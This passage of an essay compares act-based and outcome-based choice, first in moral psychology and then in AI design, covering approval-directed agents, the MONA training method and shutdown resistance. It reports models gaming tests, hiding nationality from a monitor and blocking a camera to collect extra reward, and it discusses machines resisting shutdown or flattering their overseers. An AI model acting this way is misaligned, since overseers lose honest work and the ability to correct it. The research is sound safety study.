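where α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how fast she learns. Suppose a child hits other children, and each time their tears and her parents' anger amount to a result of −10. If hitting starts at 0 and α is ½, its value falls to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75.

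Years later, someone hands her a foam hammer and asks her to hit a friend with it. The model-based process predicts that nothing bad will happen and gives the blow a value of 0. The model-free process still gives hitting a value of −8.75, so she feels reluctant even though she knows the hammer is harmless. The stored value would rise to about −4.4 after one harmless blow and −2.2 after two. We would therefore expect actors who stage fights for a living to react less than other people.

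This can't be the whole explanation, because few participants can have shot anyone and learned from the result. They would have to learn the aversion from similar acts, from watching other people, or from parents and teachers who told them violence is wrong. Teaching can give a person a rule and reasons for it as well as a feeling.

Hannikainen and colleagues think people also use such feelings to judge others. Someone imagines doing what another person did, notices how she would feel, and condemns the act if she couldn't bring herself to do it. This might explain why some people condemn eating a dead pet even when it harms nobody.

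In one survey, 612 visitors to a Harvard website said how much they agreed with statements about acts and outcomes. When participants had to choose between two descriptions of how they judge other people, more chose the one about helping and harming those affected than the one about what their own conscience would let them do. But people who agreed more with the statements about acts also tended to agree more with those about outcomes (a correlation of 0.47). Many people may see no conflict between the two, though some may just agree with any statement in a survey.

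One of the survey's statements about acts compares morality to art: "When you see something, you know how you feel about it." Others concern conscience, discomfort and doing what feels right. Someone who trusts her feelings could score highly on these, while the woman who repays her friend on Friday might score lower because she thinks a promise binds her regardless of how she feels. The survey therefore mostly measures the way of caring about acts that most resembles taste.

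A person can learn an aversion to hitting from its past results without choosing by results now. If she refuses to use the foam hammer even though she predicts no harm from it, her choice doesn't depend on its narrow outcome. Similarly, someone who learned to love dancing because her friends praised her may still dance when nobody is there to praise her.

She can also act on the stored value without having an aim, like a rat that repeats the turns that once led to food. An observer might think she is trying to prevent injuries, because avoiding violence does prevent them in ordinary life.

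The history of her aversion matters more if she asks whether to trust it. Once she learns that it came from blows that hurt people, she may decide that it gives her no reason to refuse a foam hammer. But if she refuses because she thinks it is degrading to play at hurting a friend, where her reluctance came from doesn't settle whether she is right.

### Baron's charge of error

The psychologist Jonathan Baron thinks people who ignore results are often making a mistake. In *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility* (1996), he defines a goal as a standard for evaluating outcomes. He takes a conflict between a person's choice and her goals as initial evidence that the choice is wrong.

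Baron gives the example of a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill 5 in 10,000 through side effects. Some people are reluctant to vaccinate children when the vaccine can cause harm, even if it greatly reduces the overall danger. A parent whose goal is for her child to live should choose the vaccine, since it halves the risk of death. If she refuses because she doesn't want to cause harm, she acts against her own goal. Baron suggests that the distinction between acts and omissions matters in many situations, but that people also apply it where it doesn't. This overuse resembles a stored aversion that persists when the usual reason for it is absent.

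The argument is persuasive if the parent cares only about her child's survival. She might reply that she also cares about not being the one who kills her child. Her choice no longer conflicts with her goals if this concern counts as part of the outcome, so Baron needs a reason to exclude it other than his definition of a goal. It would still be hard to defend giving the concern enough weight to double the risk to the child, but that would show only that she gave the act too much weight, not that she should give it none.

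Baron also argues for setting such concerns aside by imagining a society without morality, whose members decide to invent one. Someone who says that lying is wrong because she has always thought so gives the others no reason to agree. But they all want things for themselves and care about each other, so they can agree on rules that help satisfy those wishes. Baron asks them to put aside every earlier principle, including personal ideals, because otherwise they would endorse what they already believed. He concludes that they would choose rules for their good consequences.

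This conclusion depends partly on which beliefs Baron excludes. Someone who thinks a promise is itself a reason to repay a loan has to forget that belief before the discussion starts, while someone who wants other people to be happy may keep that wish. The remaining wishes can still concern acts, because Baron allows people to care about how others behave towards them. A woman might want her friends not to lie to her even when a lie would make her happier. The society could adopt a rule against white lies to satisfy wishes like hers, and a person who followed it would refuse to tell a lie that had better results in every other respect.

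Baron also separates the ultimate justification of a principle from its use as a practical guide, so he can accept that people sometimes do better by following a rule than by calculating results each time. In *Is consequentialism better regarded as a form of reasoning*, a commentary on an earlier article by Baron, Fuller (1994) asked whether the word "consequentialism" should describe how people think or how they behave. The question matters here because a person with well-trained aversions could nearly always do what has the best results without ever thinking about results.

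Baron's standard is harder to apply to the few senders in Heidelberg who told the truth even though they expected the receiver to believe it. Five of them said that one should always tell the truth. If they wanted only money, they made a mistake that could have cost two people €10 each. Baron recommends finding out people's goals by asking them to judge states of affairs, rather than by watching what they choose. An experimenter could ask these five whether they would rather have €20 after telling the truth or €30 after lying. If they preferred the €20, their choice would match their goals, but only because the question specified how they got the money.

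## A machine that takes the action its overseer rates highest

An experimenter who wants to know what people are trying to achieve has to ask them, and they may not know. But the designer of a simple machine can write down the rule it uses to select actions. She can try to write one rule that refers to results and another that refers only to the actions.

For the first rule, the designer can use expected utility, which fits Arbital's account of consequentialist reasoning. Let P(*o* | *a*) be the probability that the machine assigns to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, and let U(*o*) be the value of that outcome. The machine takes the action that maximises

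Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*).

A chess program that searches many moves ahead chooses moves roughly for what they lead to. People can describe a weak program by its habits, such as that it likes to move its pawns. Arbital suggests that such descriptions stop working as programs get stronger, because a strong program makes the winning move whenever a habit conflicts with winning. A reader of the page wasn't sure, since an expert might still be able to tell two superhuman programs apart by their styles. Both could be right if several moves are equally good and the programs differ only in how they break ties.

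In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the other kind of rule, and called a machine that follows it *approval-directed*. As he states it in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the machine takes the action that maximises

V(*a*) = the extent to which its human operator would consider *a* a good action, upon reflection.

To use this formula, the machine has to predict a person's opinion of the action. The formula contains no outcomes and no utility function.

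### One journey, two machines

Suppose a traveller has to reach a meeting by noon and lets a machine book her journey. Arriving on time has utility 1 and arriving late has utility 0, so the expected utility of a booking is the chance that it gets her there on time.

| Booking | Machine's forecast of arriving on time | Traveller's rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The direct train | 80% | 80 |
| Two trains, with four minutes to change | 90% | 40 |
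| A full early train, after cancelling a stranger's seat | 99% | 0 |

A machine that maximises expected utility cancels the stranger's seat. An approval-directed machine books the direct train.

The traveller has different reasons for her two low ratings. She agrees that the early train would get her there, but objects to what the machine would do to the stranger. The designer of the first machine could add a heavy penalty for cancelling other people's seats, if she thought of it in advance. The approval-directed machine doesn't need this penalty, because the traveller can object to an action that nobody foresaw.

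Even with the penalty, the first machine would book the two trains. The traveller rates that booking at 40 because she thinks she has a 40% chance of making the change. The machine has records showing that the second train always leaves from the next platform. If the machine is right, the approval-directed machine gives up ten percentage points because the traveller doesn't know about the platform. Christiano accepted this drawback. In his example, an approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if better ones exist.

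The machine could reduce this drawback by telling her about the platforms before she gives her rating. Christiano thought that an overseer needs to know only as much as the machine does. If neither knows which of two boxes holds a diamond, replacing the overseer with one who does wouldn't help the machine, because it couldn't predict her rating.

### An aim in the ratings

The traveller's rating of 80 for the direct train came from a forecast of her own. If she rates every booking by its expected results, then

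V(*a*) = Σ P_H(*o* | *a*) · U_H(*o*),

where H marks her probabilities and her values. The machine is maximising expected utility again. Its designer left out the aim of arriving on time, and the traveller has put it back.

Christiano expected overseers to give higher ratings to actions with better expected consequences, and advised them to do so. He also saw that ranking the actions wouldn't be enough. Suppose a machine estimates a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse if it drives across, and believes that its overseer knows whether it will. If she always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the machine crosses. Now suppose she gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.9 to a detour when the bridge is safe, 1 to a detour when it isn't, and −1,000 to a crossing when the bridge collapses. The expected rating of crossing falls to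 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and the machine takes the detour. Her ratings therefore have to show how much better one result is than another, as a utility function does.

The two machines still differ when the overseer cares only about results, because the approval-directed one relies on her forecast. If only the machine can work out a plan's apparent benefits, they don't raise the overseer's rating, whether the plan is in fact brilliant or harmful.

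They also differ in how far ahead the machine itself plans. Suppose it could send the traveller a flattering report on its past work, after which she would rate each of its next ten bookings five points higher. A machine that tried to collect as many points as possible would send the report to gain the extra 50 points. Christiano's machine takes the action she would rate highest, without considering how that action would affect her later ratings. If she understood the report's purpose, she would give sending it a low rating.

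The overseer may not understand an action's purpose. A machine that searches through enough possible actions may find one whose description misleads her. Using the rating she would give "upon reflection" protects her only as far as reflection would reveal that she had been misled.

Another worry is that the machine may reason about results to predict its overseer. Arbital points out that a machine that imitates a person who reasons about consequences must represent that reasoning somewhere inside it. Christiano replied that the machine could also select its internal calculations by approval, performing one because the overseer would approve of it. He conceded that this has to stop somewhere, since a computer moves a number from one place to another because its program tells it to.

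Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, raised a more serious version of this worry, which Christiano reports on Arbital. A machine that learns to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, under some notion of utility it has inferred. It could then do something terrible, even kill its users, because the action scores well on that notion. A machine that followed the rule as written would not do this, because the action's V is very low. The objection is that training a machine on examples of approval may not produce one that follows the rule.

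### Training on approval, one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a method that draws on Christiano's idea. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever training gives it credit for. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that come after it:

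*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …,

where γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A program can therefore learn to take a step now because it makes a larger reward possible later, even if it earns that reward in a way its designers would have hated. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this *multi-step reward hacking* when at least two of the steps were needed and neither was enough alone.

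Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits an action only with

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in *MONA*, a blog post that shares the paper's short title, distinguish foresight that comes from the reward from foresight that comes from optimisation. A program trained with MONA can still take the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer sees the point of that step.

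The researchers compared the two methods on three tasks. In the two that used a language model, they gave both methods the same rewards, so the results differ only because ordinary training passes credit back from later steps to earlier ones.

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second copy of the model judged whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was cheating. Asked for a program that sorts a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less reward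 but did better on more thorough tests the researchers had held back.

In the second task, the model summarised an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training the model scored almost perfectly, although a monitor found almost no sign of nationality in its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's score fell sharply, so the summaries must have contained nationality in a form the monitor missed. With MONA the model scored about 70%, and changing the nationality made little difference.

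The third task is a game on a small grid. A program earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the program to push in only one. But the program can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. If the intended route takes 6 steps and the trick takes 15, they would earn 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 respectively, so a program that learns from the total score will learn the trick.

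Under MONA, the program gets credit for a step based on how it affects the prospects of a player who puts one box in the hole and stops. Blocking the camera doesn't help such a player, so a step that serves only to block it earns nothing. The researchers calculated these prospects from a second set of points, which gave 1 for the first box and subtracted 1 for each box after it. The approval in this experiment therefore includes the aim of getting exactly one box into the hole.

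*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports figures for a version of this game with a neural network. The first two rows come from data the original team released, and the last comes from Heath's experiments.

| Training | Put in one box as intended | Cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA, approval calculated exactly | 99.9% | 0% |
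| MONA, approval learned from examples (best run) | 11.9% | 0% |

Real overseers can't calculate approval exactly, so Heath trained two simple models to estimate how likely a step was to belong to the intended behaviour or to the trick, and used the difference as approval. The 0% in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because a program that can hardly get a box into the hole has little chance to use the trick. That run also had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% may come from poor approval estimates, too little training, or both.

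### What the short horizon costs

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition, since it doesn't try to maximise the total. This was no loss in the first two tasks, where the extra reward came from cheating, but it would be a loss where an unfamiliar strategy is good. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later thought brilliant. An overseer who rated each move when it was played would probably have discouraged it.

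The researchers prove that the loss comes from the overseer's limited foresight. If she could estimate exactly how well an ideal player would do from each position, the program would play perfectly by maximising immediate reward plus approval at every step, without looking further ahead itself. If her estimates describe a merely good player, the program does at least as well as that player.

Filan (2025), introducing an interview with Lindner, asks whether anyone could get smarter-than-human AI this way. Farquhar and colleagues think so, because people can often recognize a good plan they couldn't have made themselves, and a program can act faster and on a larger scale than people can. But they don't recommend the method for current systems, since they think developers can usually detect and correct cheating by those systems. They developed it for systems whose strategies people can no longer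 judge.

The source of the approval matters. In one experiment, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the result of its decision as approval for the summary. The model was still learning from a single step, but it began hiding nationality in its summaries again because this affected the copy's decision. An overseer who relied on a prediction market might have the same problem. Traders who spotted the hidden information would correctly forecast a high score, and she would reward the trick without knowing about it. If she instead waited for the actual results and based her approval on them, the method would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

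MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer.

### A machine that only wiggles its arm

An approval-directed machine maximises V, so V can be called its utility function, but that is no evidence that the machine is trying to bring anything about. Some utility function fits anything a machine does. For example, a machine that only wiggles its arm maximises a function that assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which it wiggles its arm at every moment, and 0 to every other history.

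We learn more by obstructing the machine. If someone ties down the arm of a machine whose motor runs on a timer, the motor keeps pulling against the rope. A machine that forecasts whether its arm will move, and ranks outcomes by how much the arm moves, would look for a way to cut the rope, or would have hidden it the day before. Until the rope appeared, the two machines behaved alike and the same utility function fit both.

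Farquhar and colleagues apply a similar test to training methods. In their terms, a system has a *control incentive* over something if it could score higher by controlling it. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and look for a path from the current action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action's score. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward. In MONA, they run only through the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. The program therefore has an incentive to make its current step look good to the overseer, but not to arrange for better ratings later.

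This analysis describes what training rewards, but a trained network may end up pursuing something else. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might think about its own future and take one step that commits its later selves to a plan. The training does not rule this out, even though it does not reward it.

### Preferences about the future and other preferences

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a distinction that separates the arm-wiggler from the stamp-collecting robot. A machine with *preferences over future states* compares courses of action by the state of the world after they end, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. A machine that cares about the years 3000 and 4000 still has preferences over future states, because it doesn't care what it does in the meantime. A person's wish to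 go to a football game is a preference of the other kind, because it depends on the journey, the match and what she expects to happen afterwards.

Byrnes responds to the claim that no powerful machine could be willing to let people correct it or switch it off. A machine that cares only about how many paperclips eventually exist has a reason to resist, since it can make more if it stays on. Byrnes suggests that a machine could instead judge each plan by two standards, whether there will be many paperclips and whether "the humans will remain in control". A plan to disable the off switch would do badly on the second.

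One critic pointed out that earlier proposals for such machines had already assigned values to whole histories. Another objected that Byrnes's alternative is about consequences too, because whether people remain in control is a fact about how the world goes, and the machine has to forecast how its plan would affect their control. On this view, everything Byrnes wants fits into a utility function over possible worlds, and he has merely chosen a more complicated one.

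The critic seems right about the example. A machine that prefers plans under which people stay in control is still selecting for narrow outcomes, but over the whole period instead of only at the end. That difference matters to the people involved. Suppose two plans lead to the same world in the year 3000, with the same paperclips and people in charge, but under one of them the machine locks everyone out for the first hundred years. A machine that ranks plans only by how the world is in the year 3000 would rate these two equally, while Byrnes's machine would prefer the one that keeps people in control throughout.

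So his distinction differs from the one between an act and its results. A preference that people are never locked out falls on his second side, though it concerns what follows from the machine's actions. A preference for not being the one who locks them out would concern the act. A machine that prefers that people are never locked out might lock them out for a day to prevent someone else from doing so for a year, whereas a machine that prefers not to be the one who locks them out would refuse.

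The critic also doubted that the mixture would last. If the standard about human control is vague or inconsistent, a very capable machine might exploit the gaps in it until only the goal of making paperclips determines what it does. He wanted to see the standard written as mathematics and tested in a toy world. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to formalise such an idea, or even the idea of going to a football game, although people act on ideas like these. He claimed only to have answered an argument that the approach must fail, not to have a design that works.
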